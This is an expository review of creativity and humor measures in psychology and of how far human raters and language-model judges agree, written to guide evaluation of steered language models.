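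Panels are slow, so many researchers use short tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. The best known is the Alternative Uses Task, which gives people two or three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick or a paper clip.

The simplest score is fluency, the number of uses a person lists. Flexibility is the number of categories those uses fall into, so using a rubber band to tie up plastic bags and using it to bundle wires count as one category. Originality is harder to score, and researchers use either rarity or ratings.

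Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, used rarity:

| Share of participants who gave the use | Points | Example for a rubber band |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 0 | Tying up hair |
| 3–10% | 1 | String |
| 1–3% | 2 | Tourniquet |
| Under 1% | 3 | Dental floss |

Rarity scores depend on who else took the test and when. Olson and colleagues note that using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone had gone from a rare answer to one of the most common in a decade.

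Rarity scores also depend on fluency, because someone who lists more uses has more chances to hit on a rare one. In Olson and colleagues' two student samples, originality correlated with fluency at 0.59 and 0.63. Adding up raters' scores creates the same problem. Five ideas rated two points each total 10, while fifteen ideas rated one point each total 15, even though the shorter list has the better ideas. *Creativity across the lifespan*, which summed ratings, warns that the total tracks fluency too closely to interpret on its own. A steering vector that only made a model list more ideas would raise its originality score. Averaging scores across ideas or asking everyone for the same number of ideas removes most of the problem.

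Under the rating method, a few trained raters score each idea, usually from 1 to 5. Their scores agree fairly well. In *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements*, two raters' originality scores for single ideas had intraclass correlations of 0.69 to 0.78, so roughly three-quarters of the variation came from the ideas themselves.

The instructions to raters matter when an experimenter steers for more than one trait. Under the guidelines in *Creativity in motion*, raters consider how uncommon an idea is, how remote it is from the object's normal use, and how clever it is, where cleverness includes "perceived humor, irony, insight, and intelligence". A vector that made a model's answers more jokey would therefore raise their creativity ratings too. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that humor and creativity share a direction inside the model, when the overlap comes from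 the rating instructions.

There is decent evidence that scores on the alternate uses task reflect creativity outside the task. Beaty and Johnson (2020), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, analyzed the uses that 171 adults listed for a box and a rope. Four raters' creativity scores for these uses correlated at 0.43 with the participants' reports of real creative activities and achievements, and at 0.49 with ratings of metaphors that the same people wrote about a boring class and a disgusting meal. These figures come from a statistical model that corrects for measurement error, so they are higher than raw correlations. Beaty and Johnson also cite a 50-year follow-up of schoolchildren in which a similar test predicted creative accomplishment later in life.

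John Baer doubts that divergent-thinking tests can measure creativity in general. In a reply to a 2008 study of scores on these tests, he argues that creativity is not a single ability that people carry from one domain to another. He found little correlation between expert judges' ratings of the same people's work in different domains. If he is right, a model that lists better uses for a brick won't necessarily write better stories.

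### Ten unrelated words

Olson and colleagues wanted a test that no human had to score. In their Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, avoiding proper nouns and technical terms. Most participants finish in about a minute and a half.

The scoring relies on word vectors. A program called GloVe has assigned each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it across billions of web pages. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", have lists that point in similar directions, while "cat" and "thimble" point further apart. The distance between two words is

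distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between their vectors. The program takes the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs, averages the 21 distances and multiplies by 100.

The list "arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body" scores 50, which is poor. The list "bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree" scores 78, which is average. The list "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scores 95, and hardly anyone scores above 100.

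When fifty people took the test twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.73. That is about as stable as the Alternative Uses Task, for which Olson and colleagues cite correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 over a month when raters score the answers.

The correlation with Alternative Uses originality varied by sample. It was 0.50 among 57 students whom two raters judged to have followed the instructions and used no special strategy. Without that screening it was 0.32, and it was also 0.32 in a second group of students. It was 0.13 in an international sample that gave one use for each of two objects, and Olson and colleagues attribute this lower figure to the shortened task. A correlation of 0.32 seems the fairest summary, and it means the two tests share about a tenth of their variance.

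Olson and colleagues conclude that their task correlates with established creativity measures at least as well as those measures correlate with one another. This is true, but the standard is easy to meet because the established measures correlate weakly with one another. In the same samples, Alternative Uses originality correlated at 0.09 to 0.21 with a test in which people find a word to link two others, such as "neck" for "giraffe" and "scarf".

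The task also covers only half of the definition. It hardly measures effectiveness, because the seven words don't have to serve any purpose. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that high scores may partly reflect loose or overinclusive thinking, and that people can raise or lower their scores with strategies such as deliberately choosing rare words. A short program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary would presumably also score well. The test is informative in people because they find it hard to draw words at random, since one word tends to bring related ones to mind and they have to resist them.

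### Distance in longer answers

Researchers have used the same distances to score Alternative Uses answers by computer, based on how far each answer is from the object. An answer usually has several words, so the program must first combine their vectors. Beaty and Johnson compared an additive method, which sums the vectors, with a multiplicative method, which multiplies them element by element.

Longer answers received lower distance scores when their word vectors were added (r = −0.25) and higher scores when the vectors were multiplied (r = 0.47). The answers were the same, so the arithmetic alone determined the direction of the length effect. Sums of many word vectors tend to resemble one another, which probably makes long answers seem closer to everything else. Multiplying many small numbers probably has the opposite effect, because the result bears little resemblance to any particular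 word.

Human raters also gave higher creativity scores to longer answers (r = 0.41). Their ratings correlated at −0.37 with the additive distance scores and at 0.91 with the multiplicative scores. Beaty and Johnson attribute the negative correlation to answer length.

A rough calculation suggests that length only partly explains the additive method's poor result and the multiplicative method's good one. If two scores are related only through length, their correlation should be close to the product of their correlations with length. For the additive method that product is −0.25 × 0.41, or about −0.10, much weaker than the observed −0.37. For the multiplicative method it is 0.47 × 0.41, or about 0.19, far below the observed 0.91.

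Even at 0.91, the computer's scores were not interchangeable with the raters'. Beaty and Johnson correlated both with other facts about the participants:

| | Human creativity ratings | Semantic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Creative activities and achievements | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Fluid intelligence (solving new problems) | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Openness to experience | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Cronbach and Meehl would look at the whole pattern of correlations. Human ratings relate to other measures roughly as a theory of creativity predicts, while semantic distance relates to them only weakly. A correlation of 0.91 between the two leaves 17 percent of the variance unshared, which was enough for the link with openness to disappear. Someone who validates an automated judge only by its agreement with human raters could miss such a gap.

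Semantic distance also keeps rising past the point where responses are creative. Beaty and Johnson describe an earlier experiment that asked people for common, creative or random responses. Common responses had the lowest semantic distance, creative ones had more, and random ones had the most. People who tried to be creative avoided nonsense without being told to. A steered model might not, and its distance score would then improve as its responses went from creative to random.

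### Three meanings of a sense of humor

Having a good sense of humor can mean being funny, laughing easily, or using jokes to get through bad days. Psychologists measure these separately, as humor production, humor appreciation and humor style.

To measure humor production, researchers ask people to be funny and have others rate the results. Participants usually write new captions for cartoons that have had their captions removed. Everyone works from the same picture, so differences in ratings come from the captions. Hennessey and colleagues report consistently high agreement among graduate students who rated cartoon captions for creativity. A caption can be creative without being funny, so this doesn't guarantee that judges would agree on funniness.

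Greengross and Miller (2011), in *Humor Ability Reveals Intelligence, Predicts Mating Success, and Is Higher in Males*, had 400 university students write captions for three cartoons and had judges rate how funny they were. The students also took a vocabulary test and a test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns. Higher scores on both tests modestly predicted funnier captions. Some correlation is expected, because a good caption requires noticing what is odd in a picture and putting it concisely. But because the captions are written, part of the correlation may come from skill with words that would improve any short text, much as reading ability may have affected scores on the "Sense of Humor" subtest that Campbell and Fiske discussed.

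In tests of humor appreciation, participants rate jokes and cartoons chosen by the researcher, who uses the ratings to learn about the participants. In one of the best known, the 3 WD test by the psychologist Willibald Ruch, participants rate the funniness and aversiveness of jokes that resolve neatly, jokes that remain nonsensical and jokes about sex. If two people rate the same nonsense joke very differently, researchers interpret this as a difference in their taste.

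An automated judge that scores steered replies is like someone taking an appreciation test, because its score for a joke depends on both the joke and the judge's preferences. Researchers can't separate the two with a single judge. With a human panel, they can at least see how much preferences differ and average over them.

The Humor Styles Questionnaire, which Martin and colleagues published in 2003, asks people about themselves. It has 32 statements, eight for each of four styles:

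- **Affiliative:** joking to amuse others and put them at ease.
- **Self-enhancing:** finding the funny side of one's own troubles.
- **Aggressive:** teasing and ridicule.
- **Self-defeating:** making oneself the butt of the joke to win approval.

Each scale is fairly consistent internally, with reliabilities from 0.77 to 0.81. The scales also relate to personality in sensible ways. For example, extraverts report more affiliative humor, and disagreeable people report more aggressive humor.

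Questionnaires about sense of humor don't show whether a person is funny. In 1996, Köhler and Ruch compared such questionnaires with performance tests and found little relation between what people reported and how well they did on the tests. People may overrate their wit, and many of the questions concern habits rather than ability, so someone who jokes constantly but badly can still score high.

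The distinction matters when a researcher gives a questionnaire to a steered model. A humor vector could easily make the model agree that it loves to make people laugh, since a humorous character would typically say so. That would be a change in self-description, which in people is the weakest of these guides to funniness. A claim that a model became funnier is about the humor it produces, and the closest human test is a caption task with a panel of raters.

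### Incongruity and wordplay without a joke

Researchers could try to measure humor without raters by counting its elements. Most theories of verbal humor involve incongruity, a clash between what a listener expects and what comes next. Puns are easy to detect because they depend on a word with two meanings.

The difficulty is that the ingredients are common in text that isn't funny. Take three answers to the riddle "Why did the gardener fire the cactus?" (all invented here):

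> Because Tuesday is a trombone.

> Because it was a prickly character.

> It kept showing up to work, and the job was watering.

The trombone answer is the most incongruous, but few people would laugh at it. The "prickly" answer contains a correct pun that many readers have seen before. Readers can judge whether the last answer is funny, but it contains no wordplay and uses only ordinary words about gardens and jobs. A score based on semantic distance would probably rank the trombone answer first, for the same reason that random responses scored higher than creative ones in the word experiments.

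The psychologist Jerry Suls proposed in 1972 that people get a joke in two stages. They first notice that the ending violates an expectation, then look for a rule that makes the ending follow from the setup. The trombone answer fails at the second stage because no such rule exists. The model resembles the two-part definition of creativity, with incongruity (the first stage) in place of originality and resolution (the second) in place of effectiveness.

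Resolving an incongruity isn't enough to make it funny either. The "prickly" pun resolves perfectly, and so do many puzzles and detective stories that nobody considers jokes. How funny a resolved incongruity is depends on things like timing, familiarity, the subject and the audience, which a count of puns or surprising words doesn't measure.

### From people to a steered model

Researchers validated most of these tests by showing that people who score higher are also more creative or funnier by some other standard. That is evidence about differences between people, whereas a steering experiment is about a change within one model. Two traits can be related one way across people and the opposite way within one person. For example, faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more.

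Scores on the Divergent Association Task could be misinterpreted in the same way. People who name words that are distant in meaning may be searching their memories widely and holding back obvious associations, habits that may help with other creative work. A steering vector could increase the distance between a model's words just by making its word choice more erratic, which would not help with other creative work. Researchers would have to test whether a creativity vector that raises this score also improves the model's stories or solutions to problems.

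Correlations between creativity measures already look different across language models than across people. Hou and colleagues tested 17 models on eight tasks, including Alternative Uses and Divergent Association. Measures of novelty often had weak or negative correlations with the other measures, so a model that ranked high for novelty could rank low for quality. The largest commercial models led smaller open ones by about 15 percent in creative writing and logical reasoning but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. Hou and colleagues suggest that developers have paid less attention to divergent thinking in training. Alternatively, listing unrelated words or uses for a brick may capture little of what makes a model good at writing. Seventeen models is a small sample for correlations, and Hou and colleagues think the links are weak mainly because the tasks define novelty in different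 ways. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that correlations found in people will hold for models.

Instructions alone can also change the scores. Hennessey and colleagues note that people do better on creativity tests when told that creative answers will be valued. Language models respond to prompts at least as readily. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-it a varied set of personas to answer as, without retraining or steering the model. Its originality on the Alternative Uses Task rose by 26.1 percent over the task prompt alone, and the diversity of its responses rose by 78.8 percent. Another language model provided the automated judgments. If a steering vector raises originality by a similar amount, it may have no more effect than a line in the prompt, so the comparison should include an unsteered model instructed to be creative.

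These tests are hard for people partly because of limits that models don't share. A person can think of only so many uses for a brick in two minutes, but a model can list hundreds. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models…*, which compares GPT-4 with people on tests of divergent thinking, gave both identical instructions for the Divergent Association Task, on which the people averaged 76.95 and took about two minutes. The test still wasn't the same for both, because a model doesn't tire and can't look around a desk for ideas.

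A model's training data may also include the test. Psychologists have asked people for uses of bricks and paper clips for decades, and their papers print sample answers with the points each earned. The Divergent Association Task's instructions, examples and scoring code are online. A model trained on such pages could earn three points by reproducing a memorized answer that was rare among Melbourne undergraduates, such as using a rubber band as dental floss. A vector that pushed the model toward the language of creativity research might make these answers more likely. Switching to unfamiliar objects would help, but scoring rarity for a new object requires a new sample of answers, and the researcher has to decide whether to collect them from people, other models, or the unsteered model.

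## How far raters agree, human and automated

A score from a poet, a student or a language model is of little use if another rater of the same kind would have given a very different one, so many steering studies report some measure of agreement. These figures are easy to misread, because a reliability of 0.8 can describe one rater's scores or the average of ten raters' scores, and the same raters can look consistent on one set of texts and very inconsistent on another.

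### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two readers label 100 steered replies as funny or not funny, and each calls ten funny. They agree that two replies are funny and that 82 are not, so their percent agreement, the share of replies to which they gave the same label, is 84 percent. Two people who each picked ten replies at random would do almost as well, agreeing on about 82 percent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), because both would reject most replies.

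Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters exceed chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A weighted version for rating scales gives partial credit for ratings that nearly match.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, some of whom may have skipped some texts:

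α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha lets researchers choose how much each disagreement counts, so ratings of 4 and 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts. Shrout and Fleiss distinguished several versions in 1979. ICC(2,1) treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool, so differences in harshness count as error. ICC(3,1) is used when only these raters matter, and constant differences in harshness don't lower it. If one reader gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 5, 6 and 7, ICC(3,1) is 1 but ICC(2,1) is only 0.18. The "1" after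 the comma means the figure describes a single rater, and a k in its place means it describes the average of k raters.

Harshness does less damage when every rater sees both steered and unsteered replies, because it lowers both sets of ratings.

### One rater or the average of ten

Amabile's formula for the reliability of a creativity panel is known as the Spearman-Brown formula. If one rater has a reliability of r, solving the formula for k gives the number of raters that a panel needs to reach a reliability of R:

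k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, had ten people rate each text a model produced while steered toward one of six emotions. The first two columns of figures below give their ICCs, and the last column applies the formula to the single-rater values with a target of 0.8.

| Emotion | One rater | Average of ten | Raters needed for 0.8 |
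|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.43 | 0.87 | 6 |
| Joy | 0.42 | 0.85 | 6 |
| Fear | 0.36 | 0.81 | 8 |
| Anger | 0.33 | 0.79 | 9 |
| Sadness | 0.24 | 0.71 | 13 |
| Surprise | 0.05 | 0.28 | 76 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 13 raters for sadness (0.8 × 0.76 / (0.24 × 0.2) = 12.7, rounded up) and 76 for surprise (0.8 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.2)). The abstract calls inter-rater reliability high and gives a range of 0.71 to 0.87, but that range is for ten raters and leaves out surprise. With one rater per text, reliability would have been less than half as high for most of the emotions.

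The counts in the last column are somewhat too low. Each single-rater figure is an average over 19 prompts, and the reliability of a panel levels off as r rises, so prompts with poor agreement lower the panel's average reliability more than prompts with good agreement raise it. For sadness, the formula predicts 0.76 with ten raters, but Diallo and colleagues found 0.71. Calculating from their ten-rater figures instead gives 17 raters for sadness and 103 for surprise.

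Panels large enough to give a reliability of 0.8 for each text matter when a researcher wants to know which individual replies are funnier, for example to check a judge's scores one by one. But one rating for each of several hundred replies can be enough to find out whether steered replies are funnier on average, because the errors of individual raters largely cancel in the means for steered and unsteered replies.

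### When the texts hardly differ

An ICC depends on the texts as well as the raters. In its simplest form it is

ICC = text variance / (text variance + error variance)

Suppose the raters' error variance is 3. If the texts' true variance is 1, the ICC is 0.25. If the same raters read texts with a true variance of 0.16 just as carefully, the ICC falls to 0.05.

Diallo and colleagues computed each ICC within one prompt and one target emotion, across eight answers that differed only in steering strength. If a vector has no effect on an emotion, all eight answers contain about the same amount of it, and the ICC will be near zero even if the raters are good. A low ICC alone therefore doesn't show whether the raters were poor or the steering failed.

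Other evidence from the study suggests that steering failed for surprise. Average surprise ratings barely moved as the strength rose, and the same raters had an ICC of 0.05 for surprise but 0.43 for disgust, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their disagreement. They may still have been bad at recognizing surprise, which their screening test didn't cover. It used passages about joy, fear, sadness, disgust and anger. Including a few human-written texts that clearly differ in surprise among the steered ones would have shown whether the raters or the steering were at fault. If raters agree about the human-written texts but not about the steered ones, the steering is at fault.

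High agreement can also make raters seem better at judging a trait than they are. If a set ranges from ordinary answers to the near-gibberish of very strong steering, raters will agree well even if they can't tell a good joke from a bad one, because anyone can see the differences.

### Separating texts, prompts and raters

A single ICC puts everything that isn't a difference between texts into one error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, splits that term by source. Suppose several raters read replies to several prompts under several steering conditions, such as no steering and two different humor vectors. The researcher estimates four variances:

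- C, from real differences between the steering conditions;
- CP, from vectors that work better on some prompts than on others;
- CR, from raters who favor some conditions more than other raters do;
- E, from everything else, including noise.

With p prompts and r raters, the reliability of the comparison between conditions is

C / (C + CP/p + CR/r + E/(pr))

A researcher can use this to decide whether to spend money on more prompts or more raters. If the four variances were 1, 2, 0.5 and 4 (invented values), ten prompts and five raters would give a reliability of 0.72. Doubling the raters would raise it to 0.78, but doubling the prompts would raise it to 0.81, because in this example the vectors' uneven performance across prompts adds more error than the raters do. The Spearman-Brown formula can't be used to make this comparison when it counts only raters.

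Many-facet Rasch models, which Michael Linacre introduced in the 1980s, estimate a value for each individual text, prompt and rater. For a yes-or-no question such as "Did this amuse you?", the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = funniness of the text − difficulty of the prompt − severity of the rater

where p is now the probability of a yes. For a text with a funniness of 1 and a prompt of zero difficulty, a rater of zero severity says yes 73 percent of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1.5 says yes 38 percent of the time. Rating scales need an extra term for each step of the scale. The model can correct for a text that happened to get severe raters, and it flags raters whose answers don't fit the general pattern.

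This correction works only if raters score some of the same texts. Diallo and colleagues assigned each rater to a single prompt, so the main ratings alone can't show whether a group of ten was severe or its prompt drew less emotional answers. Everyone also rated the screening passages, which could provide the necessary overlap.

Both methods can separate out only influences that vary within the study. If every rater gives extra credit for exclamation marks, that credit is treated as a real difference between conditions in generalizability theory and as funniness in a Rasch model.

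### Asking the same judge again

Automated judges make it easy to repeat a judgment many times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers to a question was better. Each model judged the same 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair.

The flip rate for a pair is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6 percent across the two judges. The median was lower, at 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, because most of the flips came from a minority of pairs. For each judge, 28 percent of pairs had flip rates above 20 percent. The highest rate was 56 percent, and rates above 50 percent were possible because a judge could also declare a tie.

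A flip rate of 14 percent means that a single verdict differs from the majority of 50 verdicts 14 percent of the time. Most experimenters have only one verdict, and with two possible outcomes, two single verdicts disagree 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Yagubyan describes the rate as one evaluation in seven changing on a rerun, which therefore understates the problem for a typical experiment.

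Turning off the judges' randomness reduced the average flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the flips were not random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a judge that favored the first answer would change its verdict when the order changed, even with no randomness.

Repeated voting also helps. A single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6 percent of the time, the majority of three matched it about 90 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent took 11 verdicts. The 15 least stable pairs needed 15 trials to reach 90 percent. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests, and collecting more votes under the same wording would not reveal this instability.

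Scores from 1 to 10 also varied between repetitions. Treating each repetition as a separate rater, Yagubyan found an ICC of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures have the same weakness as the one for surprise. The answers were chosen to be closely matched and averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little true variation to detect. The ICCs would probably be higher on a wider range of text. Both judges are also old by current standards.

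Trait scores like Izawa and colleagues' should be steadier than this because they are probability-weighted averages, but the weighting does not reduce the judge's sensitivity to the rubric's wording.

### Different judges, same text

A judge may give the same scores every time and still disagree with every other judge. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026; not the Persona Vectors team) had five models score 950 responses from Qwen3-1.7B for quality and novelty, and 95 sets of ten responses for diversity. They had used system prompts, not steering vectors, to make the responses more creative.

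| Trait | Krippendorff's alpha | All five scores identical | All five within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.654 | 8.0% | 62.9% |
| Quality | 0.586 | 6.8% | 53.3% |
| Diversity | 0.392 | 5.3% | 38.9% |

All three alphas fall below Krippendorff's threshold for even tentative conclusions, but the judges disagreed mostly about degree. When Chen and colleagues compared two responses to the same prompt, any two judges preferred opposite responses at most 8.4 percent of the time for quality and 6.1 percent for novelty.

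Agreement looks much better in Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 score whether steering had succeeded, and found an alpha of 0.81 across outputs from seven methods. Within single methods it ranged from 0.33 to 0.83. Five of the seven are shown here:

| Method | Krippendorff's alpha | ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA (light retraining) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
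| Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| PCA (main axis of variation) | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| DPO (training on preferences) | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| All seven pooled | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The pooled alpha is higher than that of every method except LoRA. Pooling probably raises alpha the way gibberish raises an ICC. If some methods usually succeed and others usually fail, the judges can agree on that large difference while disagreeing about closer cases. Most trait studies use difference-of-means steering vectors, for which 0.71 is the more relevant figure.

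The two columns differ most for prompting and DPO, where Jafari and colleagues found one judge noticeably more lenient than the others. A difference in leniency lowers alpha but not ICC(3,1). They also suggest agreement was poor on DPO because its outputs may express the trait more subtly. If so, judges agree most when the trait is most obvious. Three judges would probably agree that the cactus reply with the drum roll is trying to be funny, but they might well disagree about the quieter one.

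Judges can disagree about single replies and still rank the same steering method first. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered a model's answers about climate toward values such as social justice. DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o then judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer put more emphasis on a given value. The researchers scored each of nine methods by how much more it affected the intended value than other values. The same method scored highest with both judges, at 15.25 and 15.42 percentage points.

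On the 7,200 comparisons behind those scores, the judges agreed only 59.2 percent of the time. Kappa was 0.393, which implies that about a third of comparisons would have matched by chance, as expected with three possible answers (steered, unsteered or tie). Alpha fell slightly, from 0.381 to 0.349, when Pan and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so hesitation over ties doesn't explain the disagreement.

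Each method's score combines 800 comparisons, so errors unrelated to the method mostly cancel. This was enough to identify the winner, which led by a wide margin, but not to settle the order of the other methods. One method ranked eighth under DeepSeek and second under GPT-4o, and the correlation between the two rankings of all nine methods is only about 0.5.

The wording of the question mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Pan and colleagues had DeepSeek compare the winning method with its uncorrected version on 50 items, using three phrasings of the question. It chose the winning method on 20 items when asked which response "places MORE emphasis" on the value, on 24 when asked which expressed it more strongly, and on 33 when asked which prioritized it.

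### Errors that judges share

Averaging over judges helps only with errors that differ from judge to judge. Suppose that each judge's score for a text is

score = T + B + e

where T is how funny the text really is, B is an error that all the judges make, and e is the judge's own noise. The average over k judges still contains all of T and B, while the variance of the noise shrinks to 1/k of its original size.

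Suppose true funniness (T), the bias judges share (B) and each judge's own error (e) are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Any two judges' scores then correlate at 0.8, because T and B make up 0.8 of the total variance of 1, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a panel of five a reliability of 0.95. But the correlation with true funniness is 0.71 for one judge, 0.77 for the panel and 0.79 for an infinite panel. If the shared bias is a tendency to reward surface markers of humor, a steering vector that adds those markers will raise every judge's score even when the text is no funnier, and adding more judges will make this false result look more certain.

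Language models can make the same errors for several reasons. Developers train them on much of the same web text, tune them toward similar human preferences, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Models agree with one another about jokes more than they agree with people. Judges in the same study also usually receive the same rubric. If that rubric rewards a playful tone, as Izawa and colleagues' does, judges from three companies will all reward it.

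Four of the five judges on Chen and colleagues' panel were OpenAI models, and their weighted kappas with one another for diversity ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. The fifth, Google's Gemini-3-flash-preview, had kappas of only 0.24 to 0.30 with them and scored diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale. With only OpenAI judges, agreement would have looked better and this difference would not have shown up. It isn't clear whether Gemini or the OpenAI models were right, and the four shouldn't be counted as independent votes against Gemini, because they are related.

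On novelty, however, Gemini agreed closely with the two larger GPT-5.4 models (0.81 to 0.82), while the smallest, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed less well with every other judge, including those from its own company. A shared developer therefore doesn't fully explain which judges agree.

Even near-perfect reliability does not establish what a score measures. Chen and colleagues split their prompts in half and computed average diversity scores on each half for 60 combinations of model, dataset and method. After a Spearman-Brown correction for the halved sample, reliability was 0.984 for Gemini's averages and 0.986 for an automatic measure based on the distance between numerical representations of the texts. If both had measured the same quality, they would have correlated at about 0.98. They correlated at 0.67, so the two diversity measures were consistently measuring partly different qualities.

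## Automated judges compared with people on creative and funny text

The most direct way to find out what an automated judge's scores measure is to have people rate the same texts. Researchers have done this for stories, film plots, solutions to problems and jokes. Their results range from no correlation to agreement good enough for the judge to replace a human rater. None of these studies used steered text, so they show only how well judges' scores match human ratings of ordinary writing by people and models.

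### Stories, film plots and research papers

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories by Reddit users and 100 by five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, such as creativity, surprise and elaboration (richness of detail). Each story had about 2.2 raters on average. Llama-3.3-70B, used as an automated judge, scored the same stories one dimension at a time. The study hid each story's authorship from both the volunteers and the judge.

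For the stories by people, the researchers calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how often two sets of scores put a pair of texts in the same order. The correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, compared with 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. For the stories by models, they could not calculate a correlation for creativity because the judge gave all 100 stories 5 out of 5. A steering experiment that used this judge on such stories could not detect an improvement in creativity, because the stories would already have the top score.

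The Kendall correlation of 0.23 for creativity is less weak than it looks. Kendall correlations run lower than the more familiar Pearson correlations, and for normally distributed scores 0.23 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.35. The human averages are also noisy. If one volunteer's ratings had a reliability of 0.3 (an assumed value), the average of 2.2 volunteers would have a reliability of 0.49, and even a perfect judge could correlate with it at only 0.70. Dividing 0.35 by 0.70 to correct for this noise gives about 0.5. These corrections leave the correlation for surprise at zero.

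The volunteers gave the models' stories 3.27 for creativity and the Reddit stories 3.16, a difference that chance could easily explain. Llama gave the Reddit stories 4.90 and scored the models' stories significantly higher than those on every dimension. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge favors machine-written text. Translation may have narrowed the gap in the volunteers' scores. Nine in ten volunteers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the Reddit stories into Italian, so some volunteers read human stories in a model's wording.

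A much-quoted correlation of 0.159, from *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is between an automated judge's scores and reviewers' "contribution" scores for 1,026 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. It therefore has little to do with creative writing. GPT-4o, the best model tested, reached 0.234. The judge was given only each paper's introduction, whereas conference reviewers score whole papers, so a human expert limited to introductions might not have matched the reviewers well either.

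The same study's film plots are closer to what steering researchers need. Lu and colleagues labeled 150 plots written by people as creative and 150 written by models as uncreative. Readers preferred the human plot in 88 of 100 pairs, which supports those labels. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified the plots with 51 percent accuracy, about what guessing would produce.

Most of that failure comes from the cut-off. A plot counted as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, and just three of the 300 plots qualified, all written by people. The judge's scores averaged 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for model plots, a gap of about one standard deviation. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen model plot about 76 percent of the time, which is well above chance but below the readers'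 88 percent.

Automated judges don't always prefer machine-written text. Claude favored the human writers here, while Llama favored the models. The materials probably explain much of this difference, because readers' preferences differed in the same direction. Readers strongly preferred the human film plots to the model-written ones but saw little difference between Reddit stories and newer models' work.

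### Replacing one human rater

Hou and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about the judges in CreativityPrism. They used the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror published in 2025. It asks whether a judge could take the place of one member of a human panel:

1. Several people rate the same texts, and the researcher sets one person's ratings aside.
2. The researcher compares that person and the judge to see which comes closer to the remaining raters.
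3. The researcher repeats this for every person, using a statistical test that allows the judge to be slightly worse.
4. The judge passes if it wins against more than half of the people.

The allowance was 0.15 for most tasks and 0.2 for stories rated by experts. With an allowance of 0.15, a judge could still pass if it came closer on 45 percent of texts and the person came closer on 55 percent, provided there were enough texts.

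All the judges of subjective qualities in the final benchmark passed. GPT-4.1 passed on 88 unusual uses for objects, and Qwen2.5-72B passed on three kinds of originality in 36 stories. However, Hou and colleagues had already removed measures on which people agreed poorly (kappa below 0.4), including originality in the Torrance Tests, a standard set of creativity tasks. They had also removed story measures on which the judge failed. For other measures, if Qwen2.5-72B failed, they tried GPT-4.1, then the average of the two, then the judge from the study that introduced the task.

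This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it makes the passes weaker evidence about judges in general. They show that researchers can often find a suitable judge for qualities that people agree on. A steering researcher who picks one judge in advance for a trait as contested as humor can't assume the same result. The raters, apart from the story experts, were computer scientists, who may not judge the originality of uses for a bottle as other people would.

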